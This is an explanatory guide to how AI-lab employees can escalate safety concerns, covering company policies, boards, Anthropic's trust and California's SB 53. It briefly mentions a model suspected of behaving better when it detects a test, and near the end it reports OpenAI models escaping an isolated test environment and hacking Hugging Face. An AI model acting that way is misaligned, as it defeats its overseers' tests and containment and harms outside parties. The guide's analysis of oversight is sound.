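Many concerns about AI are hard to state precisely. A researcher might suspect that a model behaves better when it detects a test. He can still make the concern answerable by describing the behaviour he saw, the explanation he fears and a test result that would lead him to drop it. Someone who thinks the whole company is moving too fast has a harder task. Asking a narrower question may help, such as what test result would make the company delay a particular release.

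OpenAI warns staff that it might not be able to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. An employee who is told that their report is too vague should add detail before deciding that the channel has failed.

### From the manager to the hotline

The line manager should either answer the employee's question or pass it to someone who can. OpenAI expects its managers to escalate issues promptly, so "I've passed it on" is a reasonable first reply if the manager also says to whom and when the employee can expect an answer. If they talk in person, the employee can send the manager a short message afterwards recording the question and the reply.

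Employees should make clear in the message that they are raising a safety concern. Ganz and Koch point out that safety researchers and red-teamers, who try to make models misbehave to find weaknesses, routinely report dangers as part of their work. An employer may later argue that such a person was "merely doing their job" and so was not a whistleblower.

With the safety or alignment lead, the engineer can go into more technical detail, such as what changed between the two versions and why the earlier result might no longer hold. An adequate reply would be a result for the newer version, a reason the old result still applies, or a decision to rerun the test. If the lead agrees with her but can't delay the release, she should ask who can. The best record is the lead's written reply, preferably in the document the company uses to approve the launch, where the people deciding will see it.

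The legal or compliance office is better placed to judge whether the company followed its own rules than whether the model is safe. The report should therefore name the commitment the engineer thinks the company broke, such as a promise in its safety framework to test the version it releases. At OpenAI, how the office classifies the report matters a great deal. The company treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern. The same missing test could fall under either heading.

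When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, and assigns the case to a suitable team. It also promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. When someone reports a safety concern, the Compliance team consults subject experts. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no comparable deadlines for it. If the engineer has evidence that someone knew about the wrong version and went ahead anyway, she should include it, because it may determine which process applies. She shouldn't allege intent just to get the faster process, since OpenAI does not protect people who raise concerns they know to be false or misleading. She should keep the acknowledgement and ask how the office has classified her report.

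An anonymous hotline is most useful to someone who fears punishment. OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line in April 2024 and can use it to exchange messages with anonymous reporters. But the Compliance team manages the line, so an engineer who has already reported to Compliance would probably reach the same office again. That could help if her first report was lost, but a second rejection would add little to the first.

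OpenAI says it cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify anyone, but the facts in a report may still identify the employee who made it, for example if only four people knew which version the company had tested. Leaving those facts out would protect her but might make the report too vague to investigate. She also has to check the hotline for follow-up questions, because if the report stalls while an investigator waits for her reply, the delay is not evidence that the company ignored her. Anonymity makes it harder to prove later that the report was hers, so she should keep any reference number the system gives her.

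An employee can usually show that they took these steps with a record of dates, recipients, questions and answers, without copying test data. OpenAI treats taking its documents outside its systems as misconduct unless the law protects doing so. In October 2026, the company defended dismissing three researchers over their handling of sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. A lawyer can advise an employee on what they may keep.

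Employees don't have to take the four steps one at a time. OpenAI lets staff go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line at any point. If the release is tomorrow, the engineer could reasonably write to her manager, the safety lead and Compliance the same afternoon.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI first published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, after criticism of agreements that restricted what former staff could say about the company. That version directed staff to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line. The 2026 version is 13 pages long, up from three, and has a separate process for safety concerns. In its preliminary review, AIWI called the 2026 version the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy of any frontier AI company and judged that it wholly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

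AIWI also found important omissions in the policy, which has no appeal process and no stated way for employees who disagree with an outcome to go directly to the board's safety committee. AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from executives, human resources and the legal team. It noted that OpenAI may have arrangements that the policy does not mention.

Anthropic has published a narrower policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI reported that Anthropic handled other violations under policies it had not made public. The table compares OpenAI's current policy with the first published version of Anthropic's.

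| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Misconduct and AI safety concerns of any kind | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| Who receives reports | Compliance, managers and several other teams | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
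| Anonymous reporting | Yes | Yes, through an outside company's system |
| Conflicts of interest | A check before assigning misconduct reports | Reports about the officer go to the company's president |

Anthropic updated this policy internally in February 2026 and published the update on 24 March. The update expanded the reporting channels and gave employees a way to make informal inquiries about possible breaches. An engineer who isn't sure whether testing the wrong version broke a rule could use it to ask before accusing anyone.

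The anonymous channel's narrow scope can still be a problem, because a release may be dangerous without breaching the Responsible Scaling Policy. In July 2026, Anthropic listed two other routes for safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. It described the anonymous channel as specifically for potential violations of its commitments under the policy. An employee worried about something the policy permits might therefore have to give their name.

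Much less is public about the other companies. In January 2026, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. By June, its comparison of six companies still listed only OpenAI's policy as public, though all six had disclosed that they had one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), xAI said it kept its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees", although a policy that covers only employees could still be published. xAI again answered that its policy was not public in the institute's later survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

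AIWI thinks the unpublished systems are unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's, though an unpublished policy could be a good one. Staff can presumably read their own employer's policy, but outsiders cannot check an employee's claim that the hotline sent every complaint to the person it was about. This makes the records that staff at these companies keep of their own cases more important.

### The anonymous process under SB 53

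California's SB 53 requires the larger developers of the most capable models to give certain staff a way to report dangers internally and anonymously. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this duty applies to companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, the institute could identify only OpenAI as meeting both conditions. But Anthropic evidently expects at least part of the law to apply to it, since it describes the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025 as its compliance framework for SB 53.

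The process is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and certain kinds of theft or loss of control of a model. It is unclear how many people this covers. It might be only part of the safety team or, on a broader reading, everyone who works on information security. AIWI notes that OpenAI does not restrict who may use its anonymous line for these reports, which suggests the company reads the term broadly.

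A covered employee can use the process to report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Employees can also use the process to report breaches of SB 53's transparency rules, which require large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. The engineer's report could qualify on either ground if her company promised in its framework to test the version it releases.

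After an employee reports a concern, the company must send them an update every month. Every quarter, it must tell its board what employees have disclosed and how it responded. The monthly updates give the employee dated evidence of whether the company is acting on the report. The quarterly reports make it harder for an executive to keep a complaint from the directors, although the directors may see only the company's summary. AIWI says the law also requires a separate process for complaints about senior leaders.

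This schedule is too slow for an urgent case. If the engineer reports on 5 March and the company releases the model on 20 March, her first monthly update could arrive after the release. The updates also don't have to include a decision, so the company could tell her for several months that it was still looking into the matter. Ganz and Koch cite the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive as a model for agencies that receive reports. It requires acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months, which is also a reasonable standard for a company when the danger is not immediate.

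The Institute for Law & AI also points out that SB 53 requires a "reasonable" reporting process without properly explaining what that means, so a company might put its own lawyers in charge, or an executive who could be the subject of a complaint. The institute adds that the law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who made an anonymous report.

SB 53 also doesn't protect everyone who may use the process. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to submit a report, but protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" that there is a danger or a breach of the law. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

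Outsiders have had little evidence of how the process worked in 2026. The quarterly reports go to directors, not the public. AIWI's June comparison found that none of the six companies published outcomes, such as how many reports it had received or resolved, or how many people had complained of retaliation. AIWI also noted in January that OpenAI's policy does not explicitly commit to monthly updates or quarterly board reports, though the company might provide both in practice. An OpenAI employee who reports a concern under SB 53 may therefore want to ask when the first update is due.

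### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led the team that writes the rules for using its products. According to Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed 'adult mode' fired for sexual discrimination*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, she had told colleagues she opposed a planned feature that would let adults create erotica in ChatGPT. She worried that it would harm users, that OpenAI could not adequately keep the content from teenagers, and that its measures against child exploitation material were not effective enough.

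OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She said the allegation was "absolutely false". A company spokeswoman said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work. The report relies largely on unnamed people for its account of what happened inside the company, and it does not establish why she was dismissed.

Other employees and members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being and AI also opposed the feature. OpenAI dropped it in March. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) attributes the decision to safety concerns among investors and internal teams. It also reports that ChatGPT's age predictions were wrong more than 10% of the time. That error rate supports Beiermeister's worry about teenagers but is irrelevant to whether she discriminated against a colleague.

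The case is weak evidence that OpenAI's internal channels were useless. The published account mentions Beiermeister's conversations with colleagues but no formal report to Compliance or the Integrity Line, so it does not show how either would have responded. Internal opposition also seems to have helped stop the launch, although it is impossible to say how much her objections contributed.

Another employee might find the dismissal frightening, and fear of retaliation can be a good reason to use an anonymous route or see a lawyer first. But that fear would not be enough to justify skipping internal channels altogether before an unauthorised disclosure. To justify that, the employee would need better evidence, such as a court finding of retaliation or several similar cases involving colleagues who had made formal reports.

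### When the process gives no real answer

Under OpenAI's policy, the company can close a safety report without answering it. When someone escalates a safety concern, the company's stated goal is to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people have been involved. The engineer could receive that reply without learning whether anyone had tested the newer version.

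She should then ask whether the people who approved the release knew about the missing test. If they did not, they lacked information they needed, and the review failed by OpenAI's own standard. If they knew and accepted the risk, they have made a decision, and asking Compliance again will probably achieve little. She can ask for their reasons and decide whether the risk is serious enough to take higher. OpenAI warns staff that it may not resolve every safety concern to their complete satisfaction, which is fair, since people can disagree in good faith about how much testing is enough.

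The problem is more serious when the person named in a complaint also handles it. An executive who approved the release has an interest in finding that the tests were adequate, and may sincerely believe they were. Anthropic's first published policy dealt with one version of this problem by sending complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the president. That is better than letting the officer investigate himself, but it would not help if the president had approved the same decision.

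Company lawyers can have a conflict of interest even when nobody has complained about them. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, which generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's legal department, because the lawyers must act in the company's interest. Employees therefore have good reason not to treat those lawyers as their own, but reporting a concern to them can still be useful, since it may be in the company's interest to fix a dangerous model before anyone gets hurt.

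An employee who discovers a conflict of interest should point it out and ask for a different reviewer, unless doing so would expose them to retaliation. If the company appoints someone independent, the channel may still work. If every available reviewer answers to the executive who made the decision, another internal report is unlikely to succeed, and the employee needs to reach someone with authority over that executive. Ganz and Koch recommend that internal channels be independent of both management and the legal team, preferably under the board's control, and that employees be able to report to the board directly.

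## Taking a concern to the board or a safety committee

When every available reviewer reports to the executive who approved a release, the board is normally the only body left inside the company that can overrule that executive. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where the law has directors run the company or supervise the people who do. Directors can postpone a release, order an outside investigation, demand records from any department and dismiss the chief executive.

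Directors are mostly part-time and depend on executives for much of what they know. An engineer who tells them that the company ran its weapons test on the wrong version of a model may be telling them something their briefings left out. Directors could also learn of a covered employee's complaint from SB 53's quarterly reports, though possibly only in summary. An employee who wants them to read her own words needs a way to reach them, and companies have published much more about what their boards can do than about how staff can contact them.

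### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Directors of a public benefit corporation must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for written commitments. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

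The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend every company board meeting as an observer and receives the same information as the company's directors. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in 2024, the other members were Quora's co-founder Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Sony's former general counsel Nicole Seligman. In September 2026, the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021.

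The committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. So if the engineer worked at OpenAI, it would not be enough for the company to tell her that the release complied with its Preparedness Framework, or that a delay would cost too much. The committee was far weaker when OpenAI (2024) first formed it. Chief executive Sam Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

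In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign *Not for Private Gain*, which opposed the restructuring, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a harsher critic, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

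The overlap between the two boards supports Weissman's doubt. The Foundation's directors have the power to remove the company's directors, but at the time of the restructuring every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have had to remove themselves. Altman sits on both boards. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes a commitment to have at least two Foundation directors outside the company's board within a year. The second appears to be Christiano, who attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

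It is less clear how the committee hears from staff. OpenAI says its leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The memorandum gives the Foundation reasonable access to the company's employees, so the committee could presumably ask to speak to the engineer. But this doesn't give her a right to be heard, and AIWI found no stated route to the committee for employees who disagree with the outcome of a report.

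Some staff do talk to directors informally. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives before OpenAI dismissed the three of them in autumn 2026. Their letter, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies, urged the company to keep working with outside safety researchers and to set clear rules for doing so. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said publicly that it agreed with their recommendations and had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. This response is poor evidence of how the committee would treat a report from a current employee, because it came from the company rather than the committee and the three had already lost their jobs.

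The committee might not think the engineer alarmist. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 15% over three years. One sympathetic member presumably can't order a halt alone, but he could make sure the others discuss her evidence.

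*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. But OpenAI's head of safety systems publicly defended the decision, so the delay doesn't show whether the committee would stop a release that management wanted.

### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic divides this power between its board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the trust as five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors. The trustees also choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs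 to the trust*.

In early October 2026, by loops' count, the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four was vacant, so it lacked a working majority. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, two of whom were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. The chief executive breaks ties, so if the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a release and the other three had not, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter himself.

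Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, keeps the trust's right to choose a majority of the board. It also gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, since it acts by choosing directors. Trustees who thought a release was dangerous would have to persuade the board or replace some of its members, which might take longer than the two weeks the engineer has.

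Anthropic's board can delay a release under its general authority over the company. But its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, so they may consider the cost of a delay. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do so on questions of safety.

Trustees have received reports on a new model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before its release, but those reports come from the company. Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board, so a complaint to her about the Responsible Scaling Officer would reach a director, but not an independent one. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists better candidates. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix,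 is the lead independent director. The trust elected all three.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's safety bodies are part of its management. In 2025, the company described an AGI Safety Council led by its co-founder Shane Legg and a Responsibility and Safety Council co-chaired by its chief operating officer. Under Google's safety framework from that year, councils like these approve the response when a model nears a dangerous level of ability, so they can affect a release. They may understand an engineer's evidence better than most directors would, but they aren't independent of the executives. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is above them. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the stockholder votes.

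At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes. The company's 2025 framework for advanced AI left release decisions to a leadership team. Directors could still object, but Zuckerberg could vote them out at the next election. Meta's Oversight Board reviews content decisions on the company's social networks and has no authority over model releases.

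American stock market rules require both companies to let employees send anonymous complaints about accounting to the board's audit committee. Staff worried about a dangerous model have no equivalent right under those rules. Neither company's whistleblowing policy was public when AIWI compared them in June 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether a safety report would reach a director.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

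In November 2023, senior staff at OpenAI took their complaints to the board, which acted on them almost immediately. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, gave the outside directors a 52-page memo about Sam Altman, the chief executive. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another, and most of its evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever didn't send it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the problem disappear. Sutskever described the memo under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

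On 17 November the board fired Altman for not being candid with them, as Nover puts it. The directors did not publish their evidence. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, then campaigned for his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever and Murati, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Five days after the firing, Altman was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

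The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, the subject of the complaints, and was willing to use it, so he had not captured the board. It was still a weak channel, because OpenAI could hardly operate without the employees who were threatening to leave or the investors who paid for its computers. A different share structure would not remove this problem. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried customers and investors at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, but its researchers can also resign.

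The episode is only indirect evidence about safety concerns. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board had an interest in justifying Altman's return, and it did not publish the full report. But the firm's criticisms suggest that the old board was partly responsible for the reversal. If the directors had explained their evidence to staff, fewer people might have signed the letter.

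An employee who reports a safety concern is also usually asking for less than the removal of a chief executive. If an engineer wants a two-week delay to rerun a test, few colleagues would resign over it and investors would lose little. OpenAI's committee now has a contractual right to approve decisions of this kind, and California's attorney general is entitled to notice of any material change to the committee's authority. A halt still might not last, particularly if a competitor were about to release a similar model. But an employee who skipped the committee in 2026 because of what happened to the board in 2023 would be relying on a case that involved a different request and a different group of people.

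The staff who had complained about Altman had used the strongest remedy the company offered, and the reversal meant it had failed. Repeating the same complaint to the new directors would have been unlikely to succeed without new evidence.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner was a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo the year before, arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or its most important technical secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and senior managers. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members.

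By his account, directors then pressed the company's leaders about security, and the leaders were unhappy that he had gone to the board. He said human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document of safety ideas that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him the memo was a major reason for firing him instead of warning him again.

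OpenAI disputes this. A spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated his concerns and that raising them had not led to his departure. She rejected his description of its security and said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined. That conflicts with his account, in which the incident happened after he wrote the memo, so they may have been talking about different incidents.

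The two accounts leave the reason for his dismissal unresolved. If his account is right, the board channel partly worked, because directors read the memo and asked questions about it. But if a company punishes people for writing to its directors, the directors will soon hear only from executives. Other staff would then have good reason to approach the board anonymously, through a lawyer or as a group, but less reason to skip it altogether, because the memo apparently had some effect.

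### What directors may know that staff do not

A director who rejects a report may know something the engineer doesn't. Perhaps a government agency has tested the newer model under a confidential agreement, or a small team has rerun the weapons test and restricted the results because they describe how to make a pathogen. The company may have decided to give the model only to a few vetted customers. The director might not be free to tell her any of this, so she would find it hard to tell a well-founded refusal from a careless one.

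This is a serious reason for modesty, but executives may also have kept information from the directors or misunderstood it themselves. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. How reliable a director's assurance is therefore depends on where the director got the information.

Suppose the engineer is 60% confident that nobody has tested the newer version, and a director tells her that someone has. Directors might say this in 95% of cases where the test took place and, if they are only repeating what an executive told them, in 40% of cases where it did not. Her confidence should then fall to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.38), or about 39%. If the director has looked at the test record, the 40% might be only 5%, and her confidence should fall to about 7%. These numbers are invented, but the difference between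 the two results is why it may be useful for her to ask, "Has anyone on the committee seen the result for the version we are releasing?" A director can answer that without disclosing anything dangerous.

### When a board counts as exhausted

If the board refuses and gives reasons, the engineer has exhausted that channel once she has answered those reasons and the directors have stood by their decision, even if she still disagrees. If they knew that the test was missing and judged the risk acceptable, another letter with the same facts is unlikely to change their minds. As with a manager's refusal, their decision may still have been right.

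If the board doesn't reply, the employee can consider this channel exhausted once a deadline has passed that she stated and the board could reasonably have met. A letter sent on 5 March about a release on 20 March might ask for a reply by the 13th. Boards often meet only a few times a year, but a committee can hold a call within a day or two if it considers the matter urgent. She should check that the letter arrived, since the directors may not have replied because they never received it.

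Some employees will have no way to reach the board. A contractor may not know any directors, and the company may refuse to pass on a letter. Someone in this position should normally ask once, in writing, whether the general counsel or the company secretary will forward a sealed report to an independent director. If that person refuses or doesn't answer, the employee can treat the board as unavailable. It would be unreasonable to expect a junior researcher to track down a director's private address. If even asking would expose the employee to retaliation, they can skip this step, though they should be able to explain why they expected retaliation.

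The hardest case is a board that depends on the executives named in the complaint. A board can still be useful if one of those executives sits on it, because that person can leave the room while the others decide. An employee should check whether most of those deciding owe their seats to the executive, work for him, or could lose their positions if they overruled him. At Meta, Zuckerberg's votes would make it very hard for the directors to uphold a complaint about his own decision. At Anthropic, an employee who distrusted the board could still write to the trustees. At OpenAI, an employee with a complaint about Altman would have more reason to approach Kolter or Christiano than the company's board, where Altman has a vote.

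## Reporting to authorities under California law

An employee in California can report a concern to the state without waiting for the board or anyone else to reject it. Two sections of the California Labor Code forbid employers to punish employees for certain reports to a public authority or a manager. Section 1102.5 is the state's general whistleblower law and applies in every industry. SB 53 added section 1107.1, which applies only to companies that develop the largest AI models. Whether either section protects a particular report depends on the employer, the employee's job, the concern and the recipient.

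### Is the employer a frontier developer?

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, a company is a frontier developer if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can pass the threshold by training an existing model further. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in revenue.

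In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. That list is probably out of date because companies have released many more capable models since then. Labs owned by companies the size of Google or Meta automatically meet the revenue test, so only the computing test is in doubt for them.

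SB 53 doesn't require the state to publish a list of the companies it covers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report, still treats which companies such laws should cover as an open choice for California. Employees may be able to tell whether SB 53 covers their own company more easily than outsiders can, because they may know how much computing power its training runs used.

Section 1107.1's ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. But only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and only they face SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Someone whose employer is not a frontier developer can still rely on section 1102.5 when reporting breaches of other laws.

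### Which employees can report which concerns?

*CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (Justia, 2024) protects any employee with reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. It applies even if reporting violations is part of the employee's job, so an employer can't defeat a claim by arguing that a safety researcher was only doing ordinary work. It also forbids employers from punishing people for reports they might make, or for refusing to take part in breaking the law. The protection for refusing covers an engineer who declines to write a false safety report, but not one who declines lawful but dangerous work.

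SB 53 made this older law more useful by making more conduct illegal. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own published safety framework usually broke no statute. Now a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its published framework, fails to publish the required report on a new model, or fails to tell the state about a critical safety incident. Any of its employees can report these violations.

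Section 1107.1 goes further and protects reports of a danger even when nobody has broken the law, but only for covered employees, meaning those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. It is still unclear how many people that includes, but the definition of such an incident that SB 53 adds to the Labor Code supports a broad reading. It includes unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that causes only property loss, whereas the bill's definition for company incident reports requires death or injury. A security engineer who protects the weights therefore has a good claim to be a covered employee.

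| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | All | Covered employees of frontier developers |
| Concerns | A breach of any statute, rule or regulation | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules |
| Authorities | Any government or law enforcement agency | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Recipients inside the company | A superior, or an employee able to investigate or correct the problem | A superior, or a covered employee able to investigate or correct the problem |
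| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Trade secrets | An exception lets employers protect them | No stated exception |
| Relatives who work for the same employer | Protected | Not mentioned |

An engineer who reports under section 1102.5 might lose its protection if her evidence includes a trade secret, such as details of how the company trained the model. Section 1107.1 has no trade secret exception, and it forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. An employee who isn't sure which section applies should ask a lawyer how much technical detail to include.

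### Is the danger a catastrophic risk?

When a covered employee reports a danger from lawful conduct, the danger must fit SB 53's strict definition of a catastrophic risk, meaning that it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The employee does not have to show that such a disaster is likely.

Suppose a model gives doctors bad advice about doses, and 200 patients die in different hospitals over a year. These deaths would not count, because the harm must arise from a single incident and medical errors are not a listed kind of harm. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the list also leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs, however much harm they do.

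SB 53 also excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify:

- information that is already public in a substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model of this general type
- harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it
- lawful activity of the federal government

A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

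The exclusion for public information might apply to the engineer whose company tested the wrong version of a model. If the new version only repeats material from a published textbook, it poses no catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The exclusion for federal activity is harder to defend. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, compares it with the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but seriously harmed people's health. An employee worried about a military use of a model might have to argue that the danger came from how the company built it.

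### How strong does the evidence have to be?

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use a large developer's anonymous internal process. But both sections require reasonable cause for protection from retaliation, including when the employee reports to the Attorney General.

The standard is reasonable cause rather than proof, so an employee can be wrong and still be protected. Luskin objects that employees need more than good faith, while the Institute for Law & AI considers the standard friendly to whistleblowers and notes that California already used it. If the engineer has only heard at lunch that someone skipped a test, she may sincerely believe it but has little evidence. If she has seen the dates on the test record and the safety lead can't explain them, she has a much stronger case.

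The timing of her report also matters because, on 10 March, the company might not yet have broken its framework's promise to test the version it releases on 20 March. However, SB 53 requires the framework to cover the review of risk assessments as part of the decision to release a model, so there may already be a breach if executives approved the release without a review that the framework promised. If there is no breach, she would need to be a covered employee and report a danger instead. But a missing test shows only that nobody knows whether the new version is dangerous. She would have more reason to think it is dangerous if, for example, the extra training had used detailed material about pathogens.

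### Who can receive the report?

Luskin says SB 53 does not make clear which attorney general it means. The text suggests California's, because it also requires the Attorney General to report to the state legislature every year on the reports from covered employees. The US attorney general would presumably count as a federal authority. It is less clear whether a member of Congress would.

An employee can report a violation of the law to any government agency, including the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. But section 1107.1 does not list that office as a recipient for reports of dangers that break no law, so a covered employee should take those reports to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

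The Attorney General also runs a whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), officials must keep the caller's and employer's identities confidential during their initial review of a call. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but lets the Attorney General share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the lack of guaranteed anonymity or confidentiality for reports to the state. The hotline's rule partly addresses this, but only during the initial review.

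In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and asked anyone with relevant information to contact his office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Section 1102.5 would protect an OpenAI employee in California who responded, if she had reasonable cause to believe that her information disclosed a breach of the law. Anyone else can respond too, but may not have that protection.

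### What happens if the employer retaliates?

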